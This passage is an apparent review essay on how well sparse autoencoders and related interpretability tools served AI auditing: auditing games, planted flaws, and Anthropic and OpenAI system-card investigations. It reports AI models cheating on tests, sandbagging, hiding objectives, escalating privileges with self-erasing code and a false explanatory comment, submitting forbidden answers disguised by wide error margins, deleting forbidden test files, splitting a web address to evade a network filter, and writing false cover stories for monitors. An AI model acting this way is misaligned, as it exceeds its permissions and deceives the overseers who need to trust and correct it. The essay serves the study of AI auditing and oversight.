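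In another case, the SAE produced a good clue, but the agent didn't follow it up. One latent's description for the model that cheats on programming tests mentioned the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent asked generic questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces relevant evidence without helping the investigator reach the right answer. A more capable investigator might close some of the gap, so SAEs that score poorly with Haiku 4.5 could do better with another agent.

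Tool design also mattered a great deal. An agent that could write its own text openings, but had no second model to generate them in bulk, did no better than with chat alone, and in two thirds of those runs it never used the tool. The agent could give the best prompting tools a hint about what to try, but the SAE tool always showed latents from the same 50 general prompts. Those prompts may not activate any relevant latent if a behaviour appears only in particular situations. The team tuned the SAE tool by filtering out latents about grammar and groups of latents with no common theme, but an SAE tool that the agent could run on suspicious conversations might do better.

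### Separating insight from good questions

An interpretability tool can seem to help when its user could have got the same information by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to prevent this confusion. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. A third of the models were also trained to explain their rule truthfully, a third were trained to give a false explanation, and the rest weren't trained to explain it.

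An AI agent saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can improve the accuracy of the best possible predictor:

gain ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here Y is the decision on a new case X, D is the set of decisions already seen, V is the model's explanation and W is the tool's output. I measures how much information W adds about Y beyond D, V and X. If a truthful explanation states the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help predict Y, however well it reads the model.

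The table shows the percentage of decisions the agent predicted correctly. Gradients measure how much a small change to each input would shift the model's answer, and relevance patching refines the same idea.

| What the agent saw besides ten decisions | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
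| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

SAE latents made no difference, even where the model's own account was false and an auditor would most want to look inside the model. Part of the problem was the signals themselves, which did no better than chance when Zhong and colleagues tested whether they could separate the facts a rule used from those it ignored. A latent can show that the model is processing the car's colour, which every model in the experiment does because the colour is in the prompt. That doesn't tell an auditor whether the colour affects the decision.

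This is a narrow kind of audit, and a latent for "deception" would not help with it. The result is stronger evidence against using SAEs to explain decisions than against using them to notice a suspicious topic.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

All these results come from models in which researchers deliberately planted a problem, and how they planted it affects which tools succeed. In an earlier draft of the secret-keeping study, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the three types of model without mixing in unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations towards the secret, which made tools that read activations unrealistically effective at finding the forbidden word. The team then added ten times as much ordinary chat to the training data.

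Szablewski and colleagues tested the problem systematically by using seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often whichever method they used, but tools could still read a quirk from the activations much more easily with some methods than with others. Mixing the quirk into the model's normal training, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise, often made it harder to read. Training a second model on the first one's answers to pass on the quirk usually made it much harder still. Szablewski and colleagues left SAEs out of their main comparison because SAEs gave them little valid signal.

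Planting a flaw can also make tools look worse than they are. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that the *Pando* models had lost some of their general conversational ability, and that their written reasoning had become easy to distinguish from the original model's. They retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The more general ability a model regained, the more the logit lens improved at revealing its rule. This result is about the logit lens, so it doesn't show that SAEs would have succeeded on less damaged models, but it is a reason to be less confident in *Pando*'s negative result.

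In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did not plant flaws. Their software looks for odd behaviour in a model's answers to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

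An AI agent then saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. SAEs didn't improve its predictions, and neither did activation oracles or a newer tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues had chosen these three tools because the tools had worked in earlier auditing games. The result held with agents from three companies, even after another AI model tried overnight to improve how the agent used each tool.

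Success in auditing games may still carry over to natural flaws. The agent was given the strange behaviour and only had to explain it, while an auditor has to discover it first. Defenders of SAEs expect them to be most useful for discovery. But nobody has yet matched the 2025 game's success in a blind test on natural flaws, where the answer is much harder to establish.

### What a failed search means

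A blind test can show whether a tool helps a given investigator with given access, but it provides much less evidence about whether a model is safe when the investigator finds nothing.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a flaw like those in AuditBench, and that auditors never raise false alarms. If they find 58% of such flaws, as agents did with the best tool, a search that turns up nothing lowers the chance to about 4.5%. On the hardest group of models, agents succeeded in an average of 22.2% of runs across the tools, and at that rate the chance falls only to about 8%. Both calculations assume that natural flaws are no harder to find than planted ones.

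AuditBench doesn't test whether an auditing agent can recognise a harmless model, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent gets ten guesses at it. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and didn't flag either of two benign models. That is encouraging, but five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and Anthropic hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

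Most games with human players are small, which limits what they can show. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked one team to examine ten models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. They say that a single team can't provide a detection rate. SAEs showed some promise, but only after the game, when the researchers already knew which models were underperforming.

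### The audit claim on this evidence

These tests barely satisfy the conditions set out earlier for calling the audit claim partly met. Beyond demonstrations that their developers chose, SAEs helped people who didn't know the answer uncover a concealed objective, and they raised an AI auditor's success with some secrets. But semantic search was a good alternative in the first case, and prefilling worked better than SAEs in the second. In AuditBench the best prompting tools clearly beat SAEs, and in *Pando* SAEs added nothing. The claim isn't fully met because no test here shows an SAE beating the best simpler method. Hostility to SAEs doesn't explain the poor results, since Marks, who ran the successful 2025 game, co-wrote several of the later studies.

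Segerie's general rule from 2023, that it is probably better to do without interpretability, fits most of these comparisons, although gradients worked better than asking the model for its reasons when those reasons were false. Segerie's firmer statement from the same year, that auditing deception with interpretability is out of reach, looks wrong for planted deception, since teams using interpretability among other tools found an objective that a model had learned to hide. Segerie could fairly reply that Anthropic had planted the objective through documents that its SAE was also trained on.

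## Use on released models and in investigations of misbehaviour

OpenAI and Anthropic have also used SAEs to investigate misbehaviour that nobody deliberately planted, including some in models that Anthropic was preparing for release. Anthropic describes its work in its system cards, the safety reports that AI companies publish with new models. People had this use in mind for SAEs in 2023 and 2024, but the results are harder to judge than those of an auditing game, where the flaw is known because somebody planted it. In these investigations, nobody has a list of the flaws that the auditors should have found.

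### OpenAI's persona feature

Researchers can make a language model misbehave broadly by training it further on one narrow kind of bad example, such as code with security holes. They call this emergent misalignment. It falls between a planted flaw and a natural one, because the researchers choose the narrow fault but not the wider misbehaviour.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used SAE latents to trace emergent misalignment to a "persona" feature, a direction that represents a type of character. This would explain how a narrow fault spreads, since training on bad code could strengthen a whole character, including its other habits.

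According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), single persona-like features control the misbehaviour as well as accompanying it, so researchers can use them to induce or suppress it. The paper also points out that earlier researchers found the persona by examining models that had already gone wrong, so they might have found a description of the change rather than its cause. It instead extracts the persona before anyone has trained a misaligned model, and compares each result with a matched random control. Because earlier work on activations had found persona and writing style mixed together, the paper also tries to separate them.

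Other researchers have reached similar conclusions by different methods. Separately trained misaligned models share nearly the same direction in their activations, and comparing weights, which doesn't require an SAE, shows that training on different narrow tasks changes overlapping parts of a model. This agreement makes the persona account more believable, but it also makes the SAE look less essential to the discovery. A more practical follow-up, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), uses the features to trace the misbehaviour to training data, which a company could then remove.

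### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes this as the first such audit of a frontier model that the company knows of. Ordinary safety tests measure only what a model does, and Anthropic was concerned that these tests might miss subtle faults in more capable models.

The team trained an SAE on a middle layer of a partly trained version of the model and checked that the SAE worked about as well on other versions. They then ran an early version and the final version on the same safety tests and ranked the latents by how much their average activity had grown. Latents for fake or fictional material had some of the largest increases. The model was increasingly representing the tests as artificial. This mattered because a model that behaves well only when a situation looks artificial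 would get misleadingly good scores.

People had to use judgement to interpret the rankings. The top-ten lists also included latents for colons in data files and for the syntax of C#, a programming language. The team chose four latents to study, and people had overwritten the automatic descriptions of all four.

To test whether these representations affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed ten latents one at a time. They did the same with four directions, each computed without the SAE by subtracting the activations on one short prompt from those on another. Suppressing some of these made the model misbehave in a few percent of one set of tests, where it had never misbehaved before. Suppressing random latents by the same amount didn't, which is evidence that the effect came from what the latents represent and not just from damage to the model.

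The simpler directions seem to have worked about as well as the SAE latents. In longer simulated conversations, two interventions stood out for increasing several kinds of misbehaviour at once. One used an SAE latent and the other used the difference between two prompts. Anthropic didn't design this as a comparison and didn't match the strengths of the two kinds of direction, so we can't tell from this result which is better.

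The SAE's main advantage was that the ranking didn't require anyone to name a concept in advance. But the researchers had another reason to look into test awareness, because the model had begun to mention it openly more often. A method that exaggerates the differences between two models' outputs, without using an SAE, also pointed to test awareness. The natural activity of the four latents predicted which attempts would go wrong better than chance, but only weakly.

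The audit also found that some latents had become less active, including one for mystical-sounding and often harmful AI characters and one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic took this decrease as a sign of real improvement, and it fits OpenAI's account of personas. Even with the strongest suppression, the model misbehaved no more than earlier Claude models did. Anthropic released the model, called for more realistic tests, and recommended making such audits a standard part of safety testing before release.

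### Monitoring the training of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic continued to use SAEs in 2026. In the February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it listed SAE latents, activation oracles and attribution graphs (diagrams of how parts of a model influence one another) as practical tools it had tried. Two months later, it used latents to monitor a model's training on a larger scale than before, as described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview.

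For this monitoring, Anthropic listed worrying concepts, such as deception and cheating on tasks, and used pairs of contrasting examples to find a latent for each. It periodically sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a latent's highest activity was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded the uninteresting ones, such as those in which the model was only reading about deception or writing fiction. People reviewed the most concerning of the rest.

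If the reference set was typical, each latent would flag about one transcript in a hundred even when nothing was wrong. Finding bad episodes therefore depended heavily on the later filtering. Anthropic does not estimate how many bad episodes the latents missed.

Some of the flagged episodes were informative. In one, a latent for strategic manipulation fired while the model searched the computer's files for information on how its task would be scored, which it eventually found. In another, Anthropic asked the model for a code change that involved deleting files, but a bug left it without a tool to delete them. The model emptied the files instead, and a latent for guilt over moral wrongdoing fired while the model was considering this.

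The model's solution was valid, and a reviewer who read only the transcript might have approved of it. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding such episodes could teach a model to override restrictions it represents as moral, and that this habit might spread as emergent misalignment does.

The clearest practical effect of SAEs in these system cards is that Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring had exposed. The company never used the latents' activity as a training signal, presumably because rewarding a model for not triggering a monitor may teach it to evade the monitor.

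However, the monitoring was a weak test of what SAEs can do that other tools can't. Most of the concepts were on a list before the search began, and Anthropic had contrasting examples of each. A linear probe needs only a known concept and contrasting examples, and in earlier comparisons probes had detected known concepts better than SAEs. The card includes no comparison with probes for this task.

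### Explaining misbehaviour after the fact

In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing, early versions of Mythos Preview did something forbidden and then tried to hide it. Anthropic used SAE latents to examine two of these cases.

In one case, the model lacked permission to edit certain files. It found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, and designed the code to disable itself afterwards. A comment in the code gave the innocent reason of keeping later comparisons between files clean. But latents for strategic manipulation and concealment fired as the model wrote and ran this part, which gave investigators a reason beyond the transcript to doubt the comment.

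In the other case, Anthropic had told the model not to read certain database records. A search that was too broad returned the answer anyway, and the model submitted it with a deliberately wide margin of error. The latents added less here, because the model had written that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". No concerning latent had fired during the original search, and Anthropic took this to suggest that the search was an accident. That may well be right, but it is a weaker inference than the one about the self-erasing code. The absence of a firing latent gives an investigator nothing to check, and it could also mean that the dictionary has no suitable latent.

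In steering experiments, misbehaviour did not always rise and fall with the strength of a related latent, which complicates removing it by turning the latent down. In another episode, the model searched a computer's memory for passwords and similar credentials. Turning down a latent for unsafe and risky code stopped the searching, and the model did the task by ordinary means. Turning the same latent up also reduced the searching, because the model more often declared the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase made misbehaviour more common, while larger increases led mostly to refusals.

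Anthropic's explanation is that such latents represent both the bad action and the fact that it is bad. At low strength they may lead the model to consider the action, and at high strength they trigger a refusal. An engineer who permanently suppressed every latent with an alarming name could therefore remove part of what restrains the model.

Directions found without an SAE were at least as useful in the search for causes. Anthropic tested many candidates for their effect on destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. The three groups that had reliable effects were all directions for emotions and personality traits, which the company had derived by contrasting activations on different texts. Directions for calm and relaxation made destructive actions more likely, apparently because the model deliberated less. Directions for frustration and careful thinking made them less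 likely.

Anthropic also had trouble explaining how training had changed the model's behaviour, because the effects of individual latents often changed during training. In some cases, a text search of the training data for key phrases and commands worked better, finding examples that had directly rewarded very similar behaviour.

The SAE also lacked at least one concept that the investigators wanted. Mythos Preview deleted a test file although its instructions forbade changing test files. A newer tool that describes activations in words repeatedly indicated that the model was considering how a grader would judge the deletion, though the model never wrote about this. The SAE had latents for knowingly breaking rules but showed nothing specific to graders. Anthropic suspected that its SAEs might be too small to have learned the concept. This could be the same kind of gap that Templeton and colleagues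 had found for London boroughs, but for a concept that matters to auditors.

### The move to probes and written descriptions

SAEs were no longer Anthropic's main tool for this work by June 2026, when it released its next major model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners. The *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes how Anthropic trained probes for dishonesty, cheating, emotions and other concerns, and ran them on every transcript during most of the later stage of training.

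An AI agent then examined the suspicious transcripts, mainly with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into a short written description. An SAE would instead give a list of latents that someone still has to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and that NLA descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible.

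With Mythos 5, the agent looked for places where the NLA's descriptions conflicted with the model's stated reasons. In one test, the instructions forbade direct internet access and a filter blocked the model's first attempt to fetch a web page. The model wrote that it would just check whether the network was reachable. It then split the web address into fragments that the filter wouldn't recognise. The NLA described the fragments as a trick to get around the filter.

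Anthropic also tried and failed to use SAEs to measure how often the model was considering its grader. It suggested that the SAEs might have no latents for this concept, or that its way of interpreting latents might not reveal which ones represented it. Anthropic thought both problems probably arose because the concept was a complex combination of simpler ones, and that more suitable data might help.

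This is a fairly direct comparison on a natural case, and the SAE did worse. The comparison is imperfect because nobody knows the right answer. NLAs can produce made-up claims, and Karvonen, Ong and colleagues had found that this kind of description didn't help an agent predict a model's behaviour. Anthropic reduced this risk by checking the NLA's results against simple probes, which broadly agreed with them.

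Probes also found at least one thing that nobody was looking for, a task for which people often recommend SAEs. A probe for boredom flagged a transcript in which the model had copied from a reference solution in the project's history and presented the result as ordinary engineering. A fixed list of probes is still no substitute for an open-ended search.

None of this seems to have determined how Anthropic released its models. It limited Mythos Preview to selected partners largely because of the model's hacking abilities, and gave Fable 5 extra safeguards because of that model's abilities in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic didn't consider its findings about graders alarming and made no change to training in direct response to them. Evidence from inside the models served mainly as reassurance. For Mythos 5, Anthropic cited it as one reason for confidence that its tests could detect major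 problems. Anthropic similarly reports in the card for Claude Sonnet 5 that awareness of tests has had only modest effects on behaviour so far but deserves close observation.

### Finding problems and ruling them out

As Lewis Smith had argued, an incomplete dictionary can help an auditor find problems in a model but can't certify that it has none. This evidence supports a verdict of "partly met" for finding problems, and supports it more strongly than the auditing games do. SAEs contributed to real audits of models that Anthropic went on to release or share with partners. They exposed training problems that the company then fixed, and cast doubt on an innocent explanation for suspicious code. OpenAI's persona feature also supports this verdict because it helped explain misbehaviour that nobody had directly trained into a model.

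The claim isn't fully met, because no audit here shows an SAE beating the best simpler method, and most don't compare the two. Anthropic also selected the examples. It presented its three flagged training episodes as a few out of many, so readers can't tell how typical they are. Outsiders can't rerun the analysis because they have no access to the activations of Claude models or to the dictionaries. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing results unfavourable to SAEs, including the missing latents and the failed measurement.

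Certifying that a model has no dangerous behaviour is much harder. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, none of the latents that changed during training was related to deception or secrecy. Anthropic treated this as evidence in the model's favour, but warned that its experiments were "far from airtight" and that an absence of evidence wasn't conclusive.

Such caution proved sensible a few months later. Before allowing wide internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic set aside 24 hours for specialists in alignment, interpretability and security to look for serious problems. They found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most concerning behaviour came to light only later, during monitored use by staff. Anthropic concluded that the check hadn't included enough of the long working sessions in which this behaviour occurs.

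A better SAE might not have helped much, because Anthropic reads latents on particular transcripts. If nobody has run the kind of session in which a model misbehaves, the relevant latent has had no chance to fire. If a model does something dangerous once in a million sessions, a test of 100,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of containing no example, whatever tool the auditors use. Elhage and colleagues had hoped that a complete list of features would avoid this problem. Without one, audits with SAEs miss much the same misbehaviour as the behavioural tests they are meant to supplement.

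The need for better assurance has meanwhile grown. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), Axios interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. The article reported in November 2026 that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Some of the most advanced models have hidden their reasoning or written false cover stories for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the control problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

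In response to the report, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

These doubts are about controlling AI in general, so they don't count directly against SAEs. They may partly result from good auditing, since staff who keep finding problems have reason to worry. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that anyone can now look inside a frontier model and establish that it is safe. If the companies had such a method, their employees could use it to settle at least part of the argument. SAEs missed expectations for certifying safety.

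## How forecasters changed their minds, and why expectations missed

In July 2024, Neel Nanda said in the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) that he was "particularly excited" about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), then the focus of the Google DeepMind team he runs. In December he gave a workshop talk, *Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), on how well they had worked over the past year and their biggest problems. In March 2025 his team announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority.

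The DeepMind team gave several reasons for changing course. SAEs had performed badly in its own experiment on detecting harmful requests, which the team found disheartening but not enough reason on its own. Other groups had also reported poor results for probing, unlearning and steering. The few successes that came with a clear comparison mostly involved simple concepts. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be this hard to find tasks where they beat other methods. It suspected that the field had put too much effort into them.

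The team also hedged, saying that it wasn't committing to give up on SAEs, that it still thought them useful for investigating mysterious failures, and that fundamental flaws are extremely hard to tell from fixable ones. It forecast, without giving a date or probability, that SAEs and related methods were "not likely to be a gamechanger any time soon and plausibly never will be".

Soon afterwards, in an on-stage conversation titled *White-box Methods for AI Control*, Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research asked Nanda whether the team had given up on SAEs. "Basically," Nanda replied. He had once seen a decent chance that SAEs would be a really big deal. After he lost hope that the right SAE would perfectly decipher a model's concepts, his "next rationalization" for working on them was that a flawed method might still help with real tasks. Changing the justification in this way can keep a research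 programme going despite contrary evidence, but experiments could test this one, and the results on real tasks didn't impress him either.

By September 2025 Nanda, who had once thought SAEs could be a game changer, was calling them "a fairly useful tool". He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he was now much less confident that he could predict which sophisticated techniques would matter. He had previously seen a low chance that interpretability as a whole would be an incredibly big deal, and now saw a high chance that it would be a medium one.

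Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gave the fullest account that December. The team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by measuring progress through reconstruction error and sparsity. It now recommends choosing a proxy task and trying the simplest methods on it first. A proxy task is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a more distant goal. In a talk the same week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024.

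Google DeepMind's leading example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the team, the best way to stop the model from treating tests as tests was to use a direction computed from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better. The audit wasn't a fair comparison of the two methods, but it does show that the simpler one was useful.

### Anthropic's longer bet

By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that the company was "doubling down on interpretability." But he also wrote that its researchers had recently moved on from single features to circuits. A year later, they had a different tool for reading activations.

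*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced that tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). The paper's corresponding author, Subhash Kantamneni, had co-led the most thorough negative study of SAE probes, and Samuel Marks is a co-author. Like an SAE, an NLA learns without labels by trying to rebuild activations, but it rebuilds them from its written descriptions instead of a list of latents. So these researchers kept the goal of discovering things without labels but switched from latents to text.

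Anthropic compared SAEs and NLAs on a version of its hidden-objective game. It trained both on ordinary text and gave the auditors no access to the documents used to plant the objective. Auditors with NLAs found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without NLAs, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This suggests that the SAE's success in the 2025 game depended more than it had seemed on being trained on the planted documents.

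In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities too. Its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing what models do. Claude and other systems had misbehaved in ways that needed investigating, including cyber exploits against real targets. Newer models could also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it riskier to rely on what they write.

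The two companies therefore reached fairly similar positions about a year apart. DeepMind had stressed both its disappointment with the ambitious approach and the new opportunities, while Lindsey's list of reasons begins with urgent new uses.

### The case against the retreat

Some researchers think the field has become too pessimistic about SAEs. Garriga-Alonso, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, describes meeting people who say flatly that SAEs don't work, and calls this "an overcorrection". On this view, fully understanding a model requires finding the concepts it uses, and SAEs are the best attempt so far at finding them. Some of the flaws may be fixable. Automated descriptions should improve as the AI models that write them improve, and an SAE might select its latents better if it could take earlier tokens into account.

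Garriga-Alonso says that SAEs did not help his own research, and that he avoided disappointment partly by ignoring them when they were most popular. His argument is persuasive against the claim that SAEs are useless, but the DeepMind team never made that claim. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had written the March announcement "slightly provocatively" to help the field shift, and that people often misread it.

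The argument is weaker against DeepMind's decision about how much effort to devote to SAEs. It depends on full understanding being attainable, which Nanda no longer thinks is realistic. Nanda grants that SAEs might catch up with probes in a year and overtake them in another, but points out that such a promise is hard to falsify. A defender could make it easier to falsify by naming a task and a date.

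### Readability and other stand-ins for usefulness

The most obvious explanation for the disappointment is that people assumed latents were useful because they were readable. People had made a similar mistake with saliency maps, images that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a neural network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained networks' weights with random ones. Some popular methods still produced much the same convincing images, so those images couldn't have been explaining what the networks had learned, though other methods passed the test.

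Anthropic ran a similar check on SAEs in 2023, and the automated readability score failed it. The result was reported in an appendix, and other researchers went on using the score. A forecaster who remembered saliency maps would have had reason to be cautious, but one precedent doesn't show how often hopes of this kind come true. Nobody seems to have compiled that record for interpretability methods.

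Readability can't be the whole explanation. The broader mistake was to pursue numbers that no one had connected to a practical task. DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 trying to reduce reconstruction error, but success at that didn't show whether SAEs were useful. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that saying 90% of a model's performance is preserved is "kind of meaningless", because nobody can say whether preventing deception requires 90% or 99%.

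Researchers could make the same mistake with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), whose output is even easier to read. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a test on the open model Qwen2.5-7B in which researchers started an NLA's training from entirely implausible statements. The NLA learned to rebuild activations nearly as accurately as one with a plausible start, yet 99.3% of the statements it produced were implausible.

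### Missing baselines

The lack of strong baselines explains the missed expectations more than any other factor. The clearest case is a probing study that began as an encouraging post. Kantamneni and Josh Engels then improved their comparisons, and that alone was enough to turn the conclusion negative.

A good alternative to SAEs was available from the start. A commenter on DeepMind's announcement recalled finding in 2023 that the difference between two averages worked very well for both steering and classification. The result appeared as one figure in a long paper on another method. The commenter's group didn't compare it with SAEs because SAEs were only just emerging.

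The timing also suggests that expectations didn't rest on solid evidence of usefulness. Several careful comparisons appeared in early 2025, and DeepMind changed course within months. A handful of such studies shouldn't have moved well-supported expectations so far.

Baselines were sometimes weak from lack of practice rather than carelessness. In *White-box Methods for AI Control*, Nanda said of Anthropic's first auditing game that researchers had spent a year getting very good at SAEs but hadn't put similar effort into investigating models from the outside. A new method can beat an old one partly because nobody has practised the old one lately, so forecasters should be wary of early wins. It also means that a few more months of work on the baseline can be worth more than another demonstration.

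### Science described as engineering

Anthropic's 2023 statement that the next obstacle was "engineering rather than science" was about half right. Google DeepMind agrees that nothing broke when researchers scaled SAEs to frontier models, but it also reports a significant approximation error "which shows no signs of going away". Engineering also hasn't yet settled whether a model has one true set of features to find.

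Describing an open question as engineering can misdirect effort toward whatever is easiest to improve. This seems to have happened at DeepMind in 2024, where better SAE designs reduced reconstruction error but brought the main question no closer to an answer. It would be unfair to blame Anthropic's wording for this, because DeepMind's own plans for 2024 included basic science, and Templeton and colleagues wrote of fundamental scientific problems only seven months after that wording appeared. They did so near the end of the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, so by the summer of 2024 its readers had reason to know that more than engineering remained.

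### Plans with many steps

The plan to make models safe by listing their features required five things to be true: models had to store everything important as directions, SAEs had to find nearly all of them, each latent had to have one clear meaning, somebody had to be able to read the list, and dangerous behaviour had to show up on it. If each has a 75% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the whole plan has a 24% chance of working, so a person could be fairly confident about every step even though the plan would probably fail.

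This explains why two groups of optimists reacted so differently to the same results. Marks realised that many people, perhaps most, had valued SAEs as a step towards this plan, and he thought they probably had "a big update to make". He had never relied on the plan himself. He thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already, so he had been treating SAEs as a fancy way of clustering activations.

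This explanation doesn't account for every missed expectation. Detecting harmful requests required only that an SAE had a few suitable latents and that these worked on new prompts, yet SAEs still lost to a simple probe. It can also be reasonable to pursue a plan that depends on several uncertain steps, and Olah was right to call this one speculative and give it a significant chance of failing. But it would be a mistake to allocate a field's effort as though the plan depended on only a few steps.

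### Lost hedges

Newspapers and governments also dropped cautions when they repeated claims from papers, but less uniformly than critics suggest. Fortune (2025) compared Anthropic's circuit-tracing tool to the fMRI scanners used on human brains, and reported that it had resolved several key questions about how Claude, "and probably most other LLMs, work", although the experiments were on a single model. But the article also described the research more cautiously, as a pathway to solving "at least some" problems. Amodei had made the scanner comparison to TIME a year earlier, so the press did not invent it.

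The Andreessen Horowitz letter is a far worse case, because it described an open problem as solved. But it can't explain why specialists expected too much, since DeepMind's researchers read the papers, trained SAEs themselves and still overestimated them. Dropped caveats mainly explain what politicians and the public came to believe.

People can also drop the qualifications when they repeat negative findings. DeepMind wrote that SAEs were a useful tool that had received too much attention, and within months people were telling Garriga-Alonso that SAEs don't work.

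### Whether anyone predicted enough to be wrong

Another account is that little went wrong, because hardly anyone had made a firm prediction. This is mostly right as a defence of individual researchers. Elhage, Olah, Templeton and their colleagues stated hopes and conditions, and researchers aren't at fault when a plan they called uncertain doesn't work out.

DeepMind's team had predicted that SAE probes would work better on unfamiliar prompts, but reported that this was largely false. Casper put a 60% probability on an SAE-based fix for harmful behaviour, which hasn't clearly arrived. Researchers' choices of what to work on also reflected their expectations. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that SAEs were "a bit of a craze" for most of 2024, and the DeepMind team wrote that the size of the investment made most sense if SAEs could transform the rest of interpretability.

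A project that is unlikely to succeed can still be worth trying if success would be valuable enough, so its failure doesn't prove that the investment was a mistake. Judging that requires knowing what chance people gave it beforehand, and memory is unreliable here because of hindsight bias: people who know an outcome tend to remember having expected it. Nanda recalls seeing a "decent chance" of a very big success for SAEs in 2024. That may well be accurate, but he doesn't give a number from the time, and a "decent chance" could mean 10% or 50%. A researcher who wants to learn from the next such project could take five minutes to write down a probability of success before starting.

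### Too few results to judge calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Checking this takes many resolved forecasts, and there are very few about SAEs. The only clean set is the ten predictions in *EIS XIII*, which one person made about one paper. The other forecasts reused that list, ended for unrelated reasons or have no clear resolution.

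Three of the ten were easy to predict. If Casper's probabilities for the other seven were right and the outcomes were independent, all seven would fail about 33% of the time. If the true chances were half as large, that would happen 59% of the time, and if they were twice as large, 8%. The result is therefore some evidence against a much more optimistic forecast, but it barely distinguishes Casper's forecast from one with probabilities half as large. Even a fairly weak test would need about 60 independent outcomes to distinguish events with a 20% chance from events with a 30% chance.

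This record can show that particular expectations failed. It can't show that sceptics were better calibrated than optimists, because most people in both groups gave no probabilities. It also can't show that interpretability researchers are generally overconfident.

### Amodei's aim for 2027

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had a goal of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, a prominent target that is still open. He gave no probability of meeting this goal, and his actual prediction had a longer deadline. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years, so by some point between 2030 and 2035, interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. He was less sure that the world had that long, since he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

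The goal's key terms are ambiguous. "By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. It's also unclear whether a simple probe counts as interpretability, how often a tool must succeed to be reliable, and which problems count. "Most" is the hardest term to assess, because nobody can count the problems that auditors have failed to find.

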